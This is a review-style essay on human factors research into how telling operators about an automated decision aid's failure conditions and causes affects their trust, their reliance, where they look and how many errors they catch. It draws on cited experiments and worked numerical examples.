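# Telling operators when and why a decision aid fails

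## What operators can be told about an aid's failures

A decision aid detects, diagnoses or recommends, while a person, the operator, remains responsible for the final decision or for monitoring. Examples include collision warnings in cars, conflict detectors for air traffic controllers and programs that mark suspicious spots on medical scans. All decision aids make mistakes, and many make more of them in circumstances that an engineer could identify in advance. Whoever introduces an aid therefore has to decide how much of this to tell operators. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have spent more than two decades investigating what operators do with this information.

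In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students at Cameron University decide, with the help of an automated aid, whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill contained a camouflaged soldier. An aid for this job might search for patches that differ in brightness from their surroundings. It would find a soldier in dark clothing on pale grass, but it would mark the slide empty if his uniform matched the brush behind him, because there would be almost no contrast to detect.

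Before or during the work, somebody could tell the analyst who uses this detector any of the following:

- its overall reliability, the share of all cases in which it is right: nine slides in ten, say;
- a failure condition, a recognisable circumstance in which it errs more often than usual: it misses soldiers in patchy brush under flat light;
- a failure cause, the reason it errs: it measures contrast and cannot pick up a figure that matches the background;
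- its confidence in a single case: on this slide, it puts the chance of a soldier at 30%.

Failure conditions and failure causes are the subject of what follows. Overall reliability and case-by-case confidence come in mainly for comparison.

### Why a pattern can be taught

Knowing a failure condition helps an operator judge how reliable an aid is in a given case. Suppose the analyst has 200 slides, 150 with good contrast and 50 with poor contrast. The detector is right on 147 of the good-contrast slides and 33 of the poor-contrast ones, so it is right on 180 of 200, or 90% overall. Its conditional reliability, the share of cases it gets right under a stated condition, is 98% in good contrast and 66% in poor contrast.

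Suppose she has time to study only 50 slides closely and must accept the detector's results for the rest. If she knows only the 90% figure, she can do no better than pick 50 at random, which will include 5 of the 20 errors on average. If she knows about contrast, she can pick the 50 poor slides, which include 17 of the errors.

If the errors are scattered at random, this advantage disappears. Any 50 slides would contain about 5 of the 20 errors, whatever anyone had told her, because nothing in the photographs distinguishes the slides the aid gets wrong. "Random" here means unrelated to anything the operator can perceive. A loose connection inside the detector may cause errors in a regular way, but if nothing on the screen changes when the connection slips, the analyst can't learn when to expect them. Operators can be taught about a failure only if the errors go along with a circumstance they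 can recognise in time to act. They can then be given situation-specific training, which teaches them before the work begins where the aid is reliable and where it is not.

Poor contrast makes slides harder for people to judge too. If the analyst working alone would get only 60% of the poor-contrast slides right, overruling the detector on all of them would leave her worse off than following it, even though the detector is weakest on those slides. Knowing a failure condition gives her a reason to look harder, but whether she should also override the detector depends on how accurate she is under the same condition.

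### Conditions and causes

The difference between a failure condition and a failure cause corresponds roughly to an older distinction in the theory of trust. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, sorts the information that people use to judge automation into performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). The review counts reliability in a given context as performance information, so failure conditions belong in that category, while failure causes are process information.

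Knowing when an aid fails and knowing why overlap, since a person can often work out one from the other. Lee and See point out that people can estimate an aid's performance if they understand its process, and can guess at its mechanism from the performance they observe. An analyst who knows only that the detector does badly in patchy brush has a rule about brush, but one who knows that it measures contrast can extend the rule to fog, dusk, or a soldier in white on snow without being told about those cases. She might also foresee the opposite mistake, an alarm at a dark stump on a pale slope. But she has to make these inferences herself, possibly in a hurry, and can get them wrong, whereas applying the rule about brush takes less inference.

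Explaining why an aid failed can also make the error seem excusable. An operator who is told "It missed him because he matched the background" may forgive the aid more than she should. In many experiments, operators are told both when an aid fails and why, so it helps to distinguish the two kinds of message when reading the results.

Knowing the conditions in which an aid fails is still useful when the aid attaches a confidence figure to each answer, because the figure comes from the same machinery as the answer. When a soldier matches his background perfectly, the detector registers no contrast and may report an empty slide with high confidence. An operator who knows that the detector misses targets without contrast has reason to doubt that figure.

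### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is the operator's belief that the aid will do its job. For example, an analyst who rates the detector 8 out of 10 before the next slide is expressing trust. Lee and See define trust a little more strictly, as an attitude that grows out of beliefs about the aid and shapes intentions. They add that it applies only where a person depends on the aid and the result is uncertain.

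Reliance is the act of following an aid or leaving it unchecked. An analyst who skips a slide because the detector marked it empty is relying on the detector. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect...* takes up Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which is assuming that all is well when the alarm is silent. The broader sense covers both, but the distinction is useful because false alarms and misses affect people differently.

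Trust influences whether operators rely on an aid but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated controller and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or who find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on operators' confidence in their own skill. Experimenters who measure only trust therefore can't be sure how operators will behave.

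The standard terms for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on an aid when the operator would do better not to. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They say that people who misuse automation have inadvertently violated one of the assumptions on which it depends. This supports naming failure conditions, because a failure condition is often a situation in which such an assumption is false, as when a detector that assumes contrast is used where there is none.

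Disuse is ignoring an aid when the operator would do better to rely on it, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and many of the false alarms to designers who forgot how rare the target is. Suppose soldiers appear in 10 of 1,000 slides, and a detector finds all 10 but also raises a false alarm on 5% of the empty slides. It is right about 95% of the time, yet about five in six of its alarms are false. An analyst told only the 95% figure would be little prepared for so many false alarms, and if she switched the detector off because of them, she would lose an aid that finds every soldier.

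Complacency means monitoring an automated task less than is warranted, so that the operator misses its failures or notices them late. For example, an analyst who is also answering the radio stops examining the brush because the detector has been right all day. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, affects experts as well as novices, and cannot be overcome by simple practice.

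The same review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook what an imperfect aid fails to flag or act on its wrong advice. It concludes that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. If that also holds for instruction about particular failure conditions, telling the analyst about contrast may not help her much.

### How researchers measure the effect

Three outcomes show whether knowing about an aid's failures helps operators: where they look, how many of the aid's errors they catch and how fast, and how their trust changes after they see it fail.

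An eye tracker records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests in one place, so researchers can compare how often and for how long an operator inspects the photograph and the detector's verdict. *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) paired this kind of record with failure detection. The pairing helps explain why an analyst missed a soldier. She may never have examined the brush, or she may have studied it for ten seconds and seen nothing, and only the first would be complacency. Even then, judging her complacent requires a standard for how much looking the situation warranted, since nobody should spend equal time on slides where the detector is right 98% of the time and slides where it is right 66% of the time. If knowing about the detector's failures is useful, it should therefore shift her fixations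 towards the poor-contrast slides. If it only makes her look longer at everything, it has made her more cautious in general, which in a busy job takes time from other tasks.

Detection rate is the share of the aid's errors that the operator catches, and detection time is the delay between the start of a failure and the operator's response. The delay may hardly matter for still photographs, but when a conflict detector has overlooked two converging aircraft, a correct response that comes too late is as bad as none.

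A detection rate on its own is easy to inflate, because an analyst who overrides every verdict catches every error but also rejects every right answer. Researchers therefore also need to record each choice to follow or override, and to separate the cases in which the aid was right from those in which it was wrong. They hope to find discrimination, the ability to tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose that before any instruction the analyst follows 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. If she follows 97% of both afterwards, she is more willing to follow the aid but no better at judging it. If she instead follows 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, she has become better at telling them apart.

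Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate it, and *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most studies did this with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. From a single rating at the end, researchers can't distinguish an operator whose trust never changed from one whose trust collapsed at the first error and then recovered. In the 2021 study, 75 people saw a series of images and then, over 40 trials, tried to pick out a target image shown beside a distractor. On each trial they answered alone, received a recommendation from an automated aid, answered again, and marked their trust on a visual scale. With 40 ratings per person, researchers can track trial by trial whether trust falls after an error and whether it later recovers.

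Asking people for an answer before and after they see the recommendation distinguishes those who changed their answer to follow it from those who already agreed and might have given the same answer without the aid. The ratings don't reflect only how well the aid performed, because the study found that outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out, significantly influenced how people adjusted their trust.

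Questionnaires do not reliably predict who will catch errors either. Lee and See cite a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that scored people on a scale meant to measure their tendency towards complacency. In that study, when the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect.

### Why more trust is not the goal

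A rise in trust is good only if the aid deserves it. After a visible error, operators may be about to abandon an aid that would serve them well, and more trust can then help. But in the experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, knowing why the aid might err increased trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted". An evaluator who used only a trust questionnaire would mistake that increase for a success.

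An operator's trust should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the aid can do. Lee and See link overtrust, which exceeds the aid's capabilities, to misuse, and say that distrust, which falls short of them, leads to disuse. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as exactly matching the system's capabilities and performance, as shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. Peters and Scharlau note in *Interacting with fallible AI* that research often tries to foster users' trust, expecting this to improve joint performance, and they ask whether distrust might help a person who receives a wrong classification.

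Calibration on average is still too weak a test for failures that follow a pattern. An analyst who believes the detector is right 90% of the time on every slide is perfectly calibrated to its overall reliability, but she is slightly too wary of it on pale grass and much too trusting in the brush. She lacks what Lee and See call temporal specificity, which is trust that changes with the aid's capability, including changes that come from the situation. They also ask for resolution, meaning that a large difference in capability should produce a correspondingly large difference in trust. If someone tells her about contrast and she takes it in, her trust should rise a little on 150 slides and fall a long way on the other 50, though her average rating might not change.

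## What theory predicts that such knowledge will change

If an instructor teaches an operator where her aid is weak, and her trust comes to vary from case to case as it should, how much she gains depends on what she can then do differently. The example below uses invented numbers but a familiar kind of aid. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, simulated a tool that helps air traffic controllers find conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. The tool was very reliable in normal situations and less so when certain aircraft deviated from their flight plans.

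In the invented example, a controller judges 100 pairs of aircraft. In 80 of them, the normal pairs, both aircraft keep to their filed routes, and the tool is right 95% of the time. In the other 20, the degraded pairs, at least one aircraft has left its route, and the tool is right only 55% of the time. The tool is therefore right on 76 normal pairs and 11 degraded pairs, an overall reliability of 87%. The controller working alone from the radar picture is right 80% of the time on both kinds of pair.

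### When to follow the aid

A controller gets 87 pairs right if she always follows the tool and 80 if she never does, so she should always follow it if she knows only the overall figure. If she also knows about the routes, she can follow the tool on the 80 normal pairs and judge the other 20 herself, which gets 76 + 16 = 92 right.

The gain of five pairs, 20 × (0.80 − 0.55), comes entirely from the degraded cases. She gains because her own accuracy lies between the tool's accuracy on route and its accuracy off route. If the tool were right 82% of the time off route, she should still follow it everywhere, and knowing where it is weaker wouldn't change any of her decisions. If off-route aircraft were harder for her too, and she got only 60% of those pairs right, the gain would shrink to one pair.

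A more skilled controller, who is right 90% of the time on her own, would ignore the tool if she knew only the 87% figure, and would get 90 pairs right. If she also knew about the routes, she would follow the tool on the normal pairs and get 94 right. Learning about the routes would thus reduce misuse in the first controller and disuse in the second.

Both controllers need to recognise degraded pairs. The first controller gains an average of 0.25 correct answers each time she correctly treats a pair as degraded, and loses 0.15 each time she mistakes a normal pair for a degraded one. If her instructor describes the condition so loosely that she applies it to 34 normal pairs as well as all 20 degraded ones, she does slightly worse than if she had always followed the tool.

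### Where to look

Many operators let the automation run and check on it when they can, rather than deciding case by case. Suppose the controller has time to check 30 of the 100 pairs thoroughly, perhaps by asking both crews over the radio what they intend to do, and that these checks never miss an error.

The tool makes 13 errors, 4 in normal pairs and 9 in degraded ones. If she spreads her checks evenly, she examines 30% of each kind and catches 3.9 errors on average. If she checks every degraded pair and 10 normal ones, she catches 9.5 on average, all 9 in the degraded pairs and 0.5 in the normal ones.

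In exchange, her expected catches in normal traffic fall from 1.2 to 0.5. The trade looks excellent, since she gains 6.3 catches off route and loses 0.7 on route. The two plans would be equally good only if an error on the filed routes mattered nine times as much as one off them.

But the calculation assumes that the list of failure conditions is complete, and it may not be. The four errors in normal traffic may also have something in common that nobody has noticed. If she spreads her checks evenly, she has a 77% chance of catching at least one of the four and so getting a first hint of the problem, compared with 42% if she targets her checks. Instruction about known conditions can therefore make unknown ones harder to discover, so an organisation that gives it has a reason to reserve some checks for cases that look safe.

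The controller who neglects the normal pairs may not be complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and complacency* that we can't judge complacency by counting missed failures. Someone with several things to watch has to look away from each of them some of the time, and a failure may occur just then, however well she divides her attention. To judge her complacent, we need an optimal sampling rate, which is how often she ought to look at each source of information, given how often it changes or fails and how serious it is to miss something there. She is complacent if she looks less often than this and excessively sceptical if she looks more often, which is also a problem because other work goes undone.

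By this standard, the targeted plan is not complacent at all, though it misses 3.5 of the 13 errors on average. An investigator who looked into one of those misses would find that the tool was wrong and that the controller never checked the pair, and could easily end the inquiry there. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about safety investigations, object that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

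The optimal rate also depends on what the operator knows. Before anyone tells the controller about routes, checking 6 of the 20 degraded pairs is as good as any other plan. If she still checks only 6 after being told, she is monitoring them less than is warranted, so she has become complacent even though her behaviour hasn't changed. This matters when researchers compare instructed and uninstructed operators, because the two groups have different optimal rates.

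How far should an operator shift her attention if she monitors continuously rather than working through a fixed number of checks? Suppose a new pair arrives every minute and each of the tool's errors stands until she next looks, when she finds all the errors that have built up. Let each look cost *c* in lost work, let each minute that an error stands cost *d*, and let errors arise at a rate of *λ* per minute. If she looks every *T* minutes, an error waits *T*/2 minutes on average, and her cost per minute is

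*c*/*T* + *λdT*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2*c*/*λd*).

Errors arise at 0.05 per minute in normal traffic, when all of it is on route, and at 0.45 per minute in degraded traffic, when all of it is off route. The best rate of looking rises with the square root of the error rate, so she should look three times as often in degraded traffic. If a minute's delay counts 0.4 times as much as a look, she should look every 10 minutes in normal traffic and every 3 minutes 20 seconds in degraded traffic. She has more reason to monitor normal traffic here than with the 30 checks, because each look now reveals every error since the last one.

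These calculations show where an operator ought to look. Models of visual attention are meant to predict where people actually look. In SEEV, a well-known model by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, four things determine where the gaze goes: salience (how strongly something catches the eye), effort (how hard it is to look there), expectancy (how likely the person thinks it is that something new will appear there) and value (how much it matters to the task). Telling a controller about a failure condition mainly changes expectancy. When she sees an aircraft off its route, she should expect the tool to be wrong more often and look at the aircraft's track instead of relying on the tool's output.

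However, the salience of the track, the effort of checking it and the importance of her other tasks stay the same. The model therefore gives us reason to expect a smaller shift when the relevant information is on another screen or when something urgent competes for her attention. There will be no shift if she doesn't notice that the aircraft has left its route. Unless the display marks the departure clearly, she has to watch for it as well as for the failure, which uses some of the attention the instruction was supposed to save.

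Expectancy also comes from experience, which can contradict what the instructor said. The invented tool errs so often off route that the controller would soon see why checking is worthwhile. Real aids may be far more reliable. If an aid errs once in 1,000 normal cases and once in 100 degraded ones, the risk is ten times higher in degraded cases, but about three operators in five would find no errors in their first 50 of them. Those operators might reasonably wonder whether to heed the warning. I expect the effect of instruction to fade fastest with such reliable aids, even though the instruction is true.

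### Trust that depends on the situation

Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman (1998), in *Trust in decision aids*, treat trust as the operator's estimate of how likely the aid is to be right, given what she knows about the situation. On this account, how much the controller trusts the tool in general is a poorly posed question. Her answer should be 95% for a pair on its filed routes and 55% for a pair with an aircraft off route. She should say 87% only if she can't tell which kind of pair she has. Training then consists largely of teaching operators which features of a situation should change their estimate. The paper is also Lee and See's source for the idea of resolution.

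One way to measure the improvement is to ask the controller for a probability on each pair and take the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the tool was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is zero. If she says 87% every time, her average score is 0.113. If she says 95% or 55% as appropriate, it falls to 0.088, even though her average trust is still 87%.

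Not everyone will improve equally. Lee and See cite studies in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability while others' changed relatively little. They suggest, as something to investigate, that people who are generally more trusting may be better at adjusting their trust.

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that even an operator who knows exactly how reliable an aid is must also consider how well she would do without it before deciding whether to rely on it. In their framework, she compares the reliability she perceives in the aid with the reliability she perceives in herself, and the result is the aid's perceived utility. A controller could trust the tool considerably and still ignore it because she trusts herself more.

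Operators can misjudge the tool's reliability or their own. People who expect a machine to be nearly perfect tend to notice and remember its errors, so they underrate it, and many people overrate their own skill. Suppose the controller believes she is right 90% of the time, but the true figure is 80%. If she knows only the tool's overall reliability, she compares 87% with 90%, ignores the tool and gets 80 of 100 pairs right instead of 87. If she knows about the routes, she compares her 90% with the tool's 95% for normal pairs and 55% for degraded ones. She then correctly relies on the tool for normal pairs and on herself for degraded ones, and gets 92 right.

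The informed controller chooses correctly as long as she estimates her own accuracy at between 55% and 95%. When an aid's reliability differs widely between conditions, an operator who knows those conditions doesn't need to know exactly how accurate she is. This advantage disappears when the reliabilities are close together or when her estimate of her own accuracy is extreme. If she thinks she is right 96% of the time, she will ignore the tool on every route, regardless of what she is told about them.

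She could also get both estimates right and still choose badly. In many experiments on repeated choices, people match probabilities, choosing an option about as often as it turns out to be right instead of always choosing the better one. A controller who did this would follow the tool on 95% of normal pairs and 55% of degraded ones, and would get about 88.7 pairs right. Her trust would be well calibrated, but she would achieve only about a third of the available gain.

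Conversely, a controller's reliance could improve without any change in her trust. Lee and See say that trust tends to matter less in stable, well-structured settings, where procedures guide what people do. "If an aircraft is off its route, judge the pair yourself" is a procedure, and a controller can follow it whether or not she trusts the tool. So if an experiment found better decisions but unchanged trust ratings, that would not show that the instruction had failed.

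### What causes add

So far the controller needs to know only that the tool does badly when an aircraft leaves its route. Suppose the instructor also explains that this happens because the tool projects every aircraft along its filed plan and has no information about what the crew will do.

The controller can now predict failures that are not on the instructor's list. For example, an aircraft may stay on its route but fly much slower than its plan states, so that it reaches a crossing point later than the tool assumes. A pair containing such an aircraft counts as normal under the instructor's list. Suppose that four of the 80 normal pairs contain such an aircraft and that two of the four errors in normal traffic occur among them. If the controller connects the slow speed to the tool's assumption, she can check these four pairs along with the 20 degraded ones and use her last six checks on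 the other normal pairs. The number of errors she can expect to catch rises from 9.5 to about 11.2.

Knowing the cause also helps her within the degraded group. The tool may miss a new conflict if an aircraft has turned towards other traffic, or keep warning of a conflict that will no longer happen if it has turned away. Its answer is still right when the turn makes no difference to the pair. If she could pick out exactly the nine wrong answers among the off-route pairs and keep the eleven right ones, she would get 94.2 pairs right rather than 92. She is unlikely to do this perfectly, and working it out takes time, but a list of conditions alone gives her no way to try.

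Knowing why the tool fails should also limit how much an error damages her trust. Suppose her first ten pairs include three degraded ones, more than usual, and the tool gets those three wrong and the seven normal ones right. Its record is then 70%, below her own 80%. If she can't tell what the errors have in common, she may reasonably stop using the tool and get 80 of every later hundred pairs right. If she understands why it failed, she will distrust it only when an aircraft isn't following its plan and keep using it for the other pairs.

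Knowing the failure condition would be enough to do this for errors that fit the list. An error involving the slow aircraft would still look to her like a failure in normal traffic, and might make her doubt the tool everywhere. Lee and See draw a similar conclusion from research on trust between people, that trust can be quite stable when it rests on several kinds of information and volatile when it rests on only one. But they also expect trust to suffer when what people infer about an agent doesn't match what they observe. If the tool fails in a way the explanation doesn't cover, the controller may start to doubt both.

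Knowing the cause may also make her trust the tool too much, as it did in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments. The explanation has misled her if she also comes to trust the tool more off route.

### Discrimination and readiness to follow

Signal detection theory can separate these effects. It distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a signal from its absence, from her criterion, which is how much evidence she requires before she reports a signal. Here the signal is a wrong answer from the tool, and she reports it by setting the answer aside and judging the pair herself. Doing so is a hit if the tool's answer was wrong and a false alarm if it was right.

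If *H* is the proportion of wrong answers that she sets aside and *F* the proportion of right ones, the usual formulas are

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher *d′* means better discrimination. A higher *c* means that she is more ready to follow the tool. The table applies this to three versions of the controller, again with invented figures, and assumes that she gets 80% of the pairs she judges herself right.

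| | Wrong answers set aside | Right answers set aside | *d′* | *c* | Pairs right out of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before instruction | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 88.4 |
| After a general warning that the tool errs | 47% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.5 | 88.4 |
| After instruction about routes | 47% | 4% | 1.7 | 0.9 | 91.2 |

Both kinds of instruction lead her to reject 47% of the tool's wrong answers. But after the general warning she also rejects twice as many right answers as before, and her total doesn't improve. Only instruction about routes raises *d′*, and it increases her total by nearly three pairs.

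The pooled figures can conceal how she does it. Suppose she follows the simple rule of setting aside the tool's answer on every off-route pair and no others. She sets aside 9 of the 13 wrong answers and 11 of the 87 right ones, which gives a respectable *d′* of about 1.6. But within each group she treats right and wrong answers alike, so she isn't discriminating at all. She has become less ready to follow the tool for off-route pairs and more ready, or at least no less ready, for on-route pairs, and pooling the two groups makes this look like discrimination.

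An experimenter therefore needs to report reliance separately for each condition. If people who learn about the routes rely on the tool less off route, while their reliance on route holds steady or rises, they are using what they learned about the condition. If their reliance falls by a similar amount in both, they have become generally cautious, and if it rises in both, the lesson has mostly encouraged them to use the tool. To show that they can do more than apply the rule, they would have to reject wrong answers more often than right ones within the off-route pairs. Even then, the experimenter needs an uninstructed group for comparison, since people can spot some errors just by looking at the traffic.

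Measuring such results requires many failures. With only 13 errors per person, catching one more or one fewer changes their hit rate by almost eight percentage points, about half the improvement in the table.

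## Experiments on where operators look and which failures they catch

Much of the research on complacency builds on an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993 as *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Participants worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation with three jobs on one screen. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, ran pumps to keep the main fuel tanks full, and watched engine gauges for abnormal readings. An automated system usually reset abnormal gauges, but sometimes it failed to, and the participant had to notice and correct the gauge by hand.

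For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 14 of every 16 (87.5%) or 9 of every 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with constant reliability caught 33% of the system's failures, and those with variable reliability caught 82%. When the gauges were their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures.

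People with nothing else to do caught almost every failure, so the failures were easy enough to see. Others missed them because they were busy with the joystick and the pumps. The gap between 33% and 82% suggests how much room for improvement there is. Nobody told the variable group when the system would be at its worst, but its unsteadiness seems to have kept them checking. Useful information about failures should produce some of the same alertness without making the aid worse.

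### The same task with an eye tracker

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto repeated the experiment and recorded where participants looked. Their paper appeared in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, edited by Vincenzi (2004). They assigned 24 people to four groups of six: constant high reliability, constant low reliability, and two with variable reliability, one starting high and the other low. Everyone worked for four half-hour sessions. If a participant didn't respond to a failure within ten seconds, the gauge reset itself and the experimenters counted a miss. Participants never learned of their misses. After each session they rated their trust in the system and their confidence in their own monitoring.

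The group with constant high reliability again caught the smallest share of failures. It also had the fewest to find, two in each ten-minute block, and people often miss rare signals. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore compared it with the variable groups only in blocks where those groups also had the 87.5% reliable system. The variable groups still did much better, so rarity alone can't explain the misses.

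The other half of the 1993 result did not replicate. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found no significant difference between their two constant-reliability groups, but in Toronto the group with constant low reliability did about as well as the variable-reliability groups. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that the two procedures differed, since they couldn't obtain every detail of the original. Both laboratories found that people miss failures when an aid's reliability is both constant and high, which is a narrower finding than the one usually quoted.

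Eye tracking showed that the constant high group went longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. Each failure showed for only ten seconds, so someone who looks at regular intervals of ten seconds or less will always look while a failure is showing, but someone who looks every 20 seconds will not be looking during half of them. Across the experiment, longer intervals went with lower detection (a correlation of −0.57), and higher trust went with both longer intervals (0.34) and lower detection (−0.39). The correlation between intervals and detection uses 189 observations from only 24 people, so it is less reliable than one based on 189 separate people would be.

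Bagheri and Jamieson thought their data were evidence against complacency in these participants. If a long run of good performance had made the constant high group complacent, it should have looked at the gauges less and less often compared with the other participants. The difference did grow over the first three blocks, but it shrank from the fourth block onwards. Participants had rated their trust and confidence between the third and fourth blocks, and the questions may have reminded them to check the gauges.

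Their other argument, that poor monitoring might not reflect overtrust, is weaker. It rests on trust ratings, which didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the test had a power of only 0.3, so it would probably have missed a real difference. Participants also had no feedback on their misses, so someone who overlooked most of the failures would have thought the system better than it was. The confidence ratings are more suggestive. The constant high group was the least confident in its monitoring, though the difference was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Its members knew that the system was imperfect but saw few failures, so they may have concluded that they were missing some. That would also explain why they started to look more often.

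Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that they had no optimal sampling rate to compare these intervals with, so the experiment can show that one group looked less often than another, but not that it looked too rarely.

### Telling participants about the context

In the second study, also from 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson told participants that the automation's reliability depended on context. According to the abstract, these participants caught significantly more failures when the automation's reliability was constant and high, the condition in which uninformed participants had done worst. The abstract gives no detection rates. They tentatively attributed the improvement to participants better understanding how the automation behaved and therefore dividing their attention more efficiently.

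An aid can have the same reliability in every ten-minute block and still fail in a pattern within each block, so operators can be taught the context in which an aid of constant reliability fails. Knowing that context could help them catch more failures without looking at the gauges more often. Suppose an operator can look 30 times in a ten-minute block. If she spaces her looks evenly, she looks every 20 seconds and sees half of the ten-second failures. If she learns that the aid fails only in a recognisable circumstance that fills a quarter of the block, she can use 15 looks during those 150 seconds, one every ten seconds, and see every failure. She can spread the other 15 over the rest of the block, one every 30 seconds, in case what she learned was incomplete.

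The comparison group is the study's main weakness. The uninformed participants came from previous experiments, so the study did not randomly assign people to be told about the context. The informed participants may have differed in skill or motivation, or the experimenters may have run the sessions slightly differently. Such differences can have large effects. When two laboratories ran what they believed to be the same procedure, the constant low group's results changed substantially. The risk is smaller if the earlier data came from the same laboratory and equipment, but a randomised comparison would have removed it.

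The proposed explanation is also less certain than the improvement. Better understanding, more efficient looking and better detection may have occurred together without the understanding causing the more efficient looking, or the looking causing the better detection. For example, informed participants might have looked at the gauges at much the same times as before but examined them more carefully when they expected a failure.

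*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), a later literature review, describes the message differently. It cites the study as evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems "when no explanation for the aid's behavior is provided". An explanation suggests that operators were told why the aid fails, whereas information about context suggests that they were told when it fails. The result supports telling people about context, but it can't settle whether they also need to know why context matters.

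### What people work out for themselves

Operators need to be told about failure conditions only if they don't soon notice them on their own. *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people adapt to differences in reliability that are constantly in front of them. In the experiment, 96 participants monitored three automated displays, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under both high and low workload. They spread their attention about equally over the three displays throughout, and their detection of failures stayed mostly the same regardless of reliability.

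Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people treat several automated displays as a single system and trust them all equally. That is a mistake by the standard of optimal sampling. If cases arrive equally often on all three displays and every error is equally serious, people should direct nearly half of their looks to the 70% display, a third to the 85% display and about a fifth to the 95% display.

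However, this mistake may do little harm. If each error stands until the operator next looks at that display, the optimal division of looks would reduce the total time that errors stand by only about 10% compared with an even one. An even division gives too few looks to the worst display, but it finds errors on the best one sooner. Knowing where an aid is weak reduces this time much more when the weakness is concentrated, for instance if nearly all the errors come from one display. Teaching people the reliabilities of these three displays might therefore shift their gaze a lot but hardly improve their detection of errors.

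Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to overlook the automation's misses as its false alarms. This makes sense because a false alarm draws attention, while a miss leaves the display looking normal. Someone who overlooks many misses will underestimate how often the automation errs, and the underestimate may be largest when its errors are mainly misses. It is therefore probably most useful to tell operators about the conditions that produce misses.

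Participants also caught fewer failures when they were busier. The busiest operators may therefore have the least opportunity to learn how to divide their attention well, even though they most need to.

An aid's reliability can also drop during the work, and people take a long time to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which 60 participants inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. They first saw at least 60 cases at the aid's normal reliability of 75% or 90%. During the next 100 cases, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. Participants checked the aid's answers and pressed a button if they judged that it had become less reliable.

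Tan and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these reports. It implies the following chances that a typical participant would have pressed the button after a given number of cases:

| | Started at 75% | Started at 90% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10-point drop, after 20 cases | 14% | 14% |
| 10-point drop, after 40 cases | 49% | 53% |
| 10-point drop, after 100 cases | 91% | 94% |
| No drop, after 100 cases | 31% | 9% |

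If a 10-point drop lasted only 20 cases, about six in seven participants would not have reported it before it ended. These participants were looking for a drop as part of their job, so operators who are busy with other work and not expecting one would presumably take longer.

The last row affects how to interpret the paper's main result. Tan and colleagues calculate the detection threshold, the loss of reliability at which half of the participants would report a failure. After 100 cases the threshold was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 points for the 90% aid, so high initial reliability appears to make people slower to recognise a decline. But participants with the 75% aid were also much more likely to report a decline that had not happened, so much of their lower threshold may reflect a greater readiness to press the button. Participants with the 90% aid were better at distinguishing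 a 10-point drop from no drop. They also had an easier task, because a fall from 90% to 80% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 75% to 65% raises it by only two-fifths.

A drop in reliability that comes and goes with conditions is even harder to learn from experience. Suppose an operator keeps a single estimate of the aid's reliability and adjusts it slightly after each right or wrong answer. If good and poor conditions alternate, her estimate will stay near the overall average, too low in good conditions and too high in poor ones. She needs a separate estimate for each, and she has to work out which of the many features in front of her distinguishes them. If an instructor names the condition, she does not have to search for it and can change her behaviour the first time it occurs. Instruction should help most with rare or brief conditions, which give her the least chance to learn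 for herself.

### Failures without a pattern

Most monitoring experiments can't test this advantage, because the aid's failures follow no pattern that participants could be taught. Each participant gets a fixed number of failures, scheduled at random, and so can learn only how often the aid fails. In a typical simulation of air traffic control, the conflict detector misses one pair of aircraft and detects another, and participants have no way to discover why. In real aviation and defence work, reliability often changes with the circumstances, and experienced operators use those circumstances to predict when they will have to step in. Researchers who run such experiments have called the random scheduling a major limitation.

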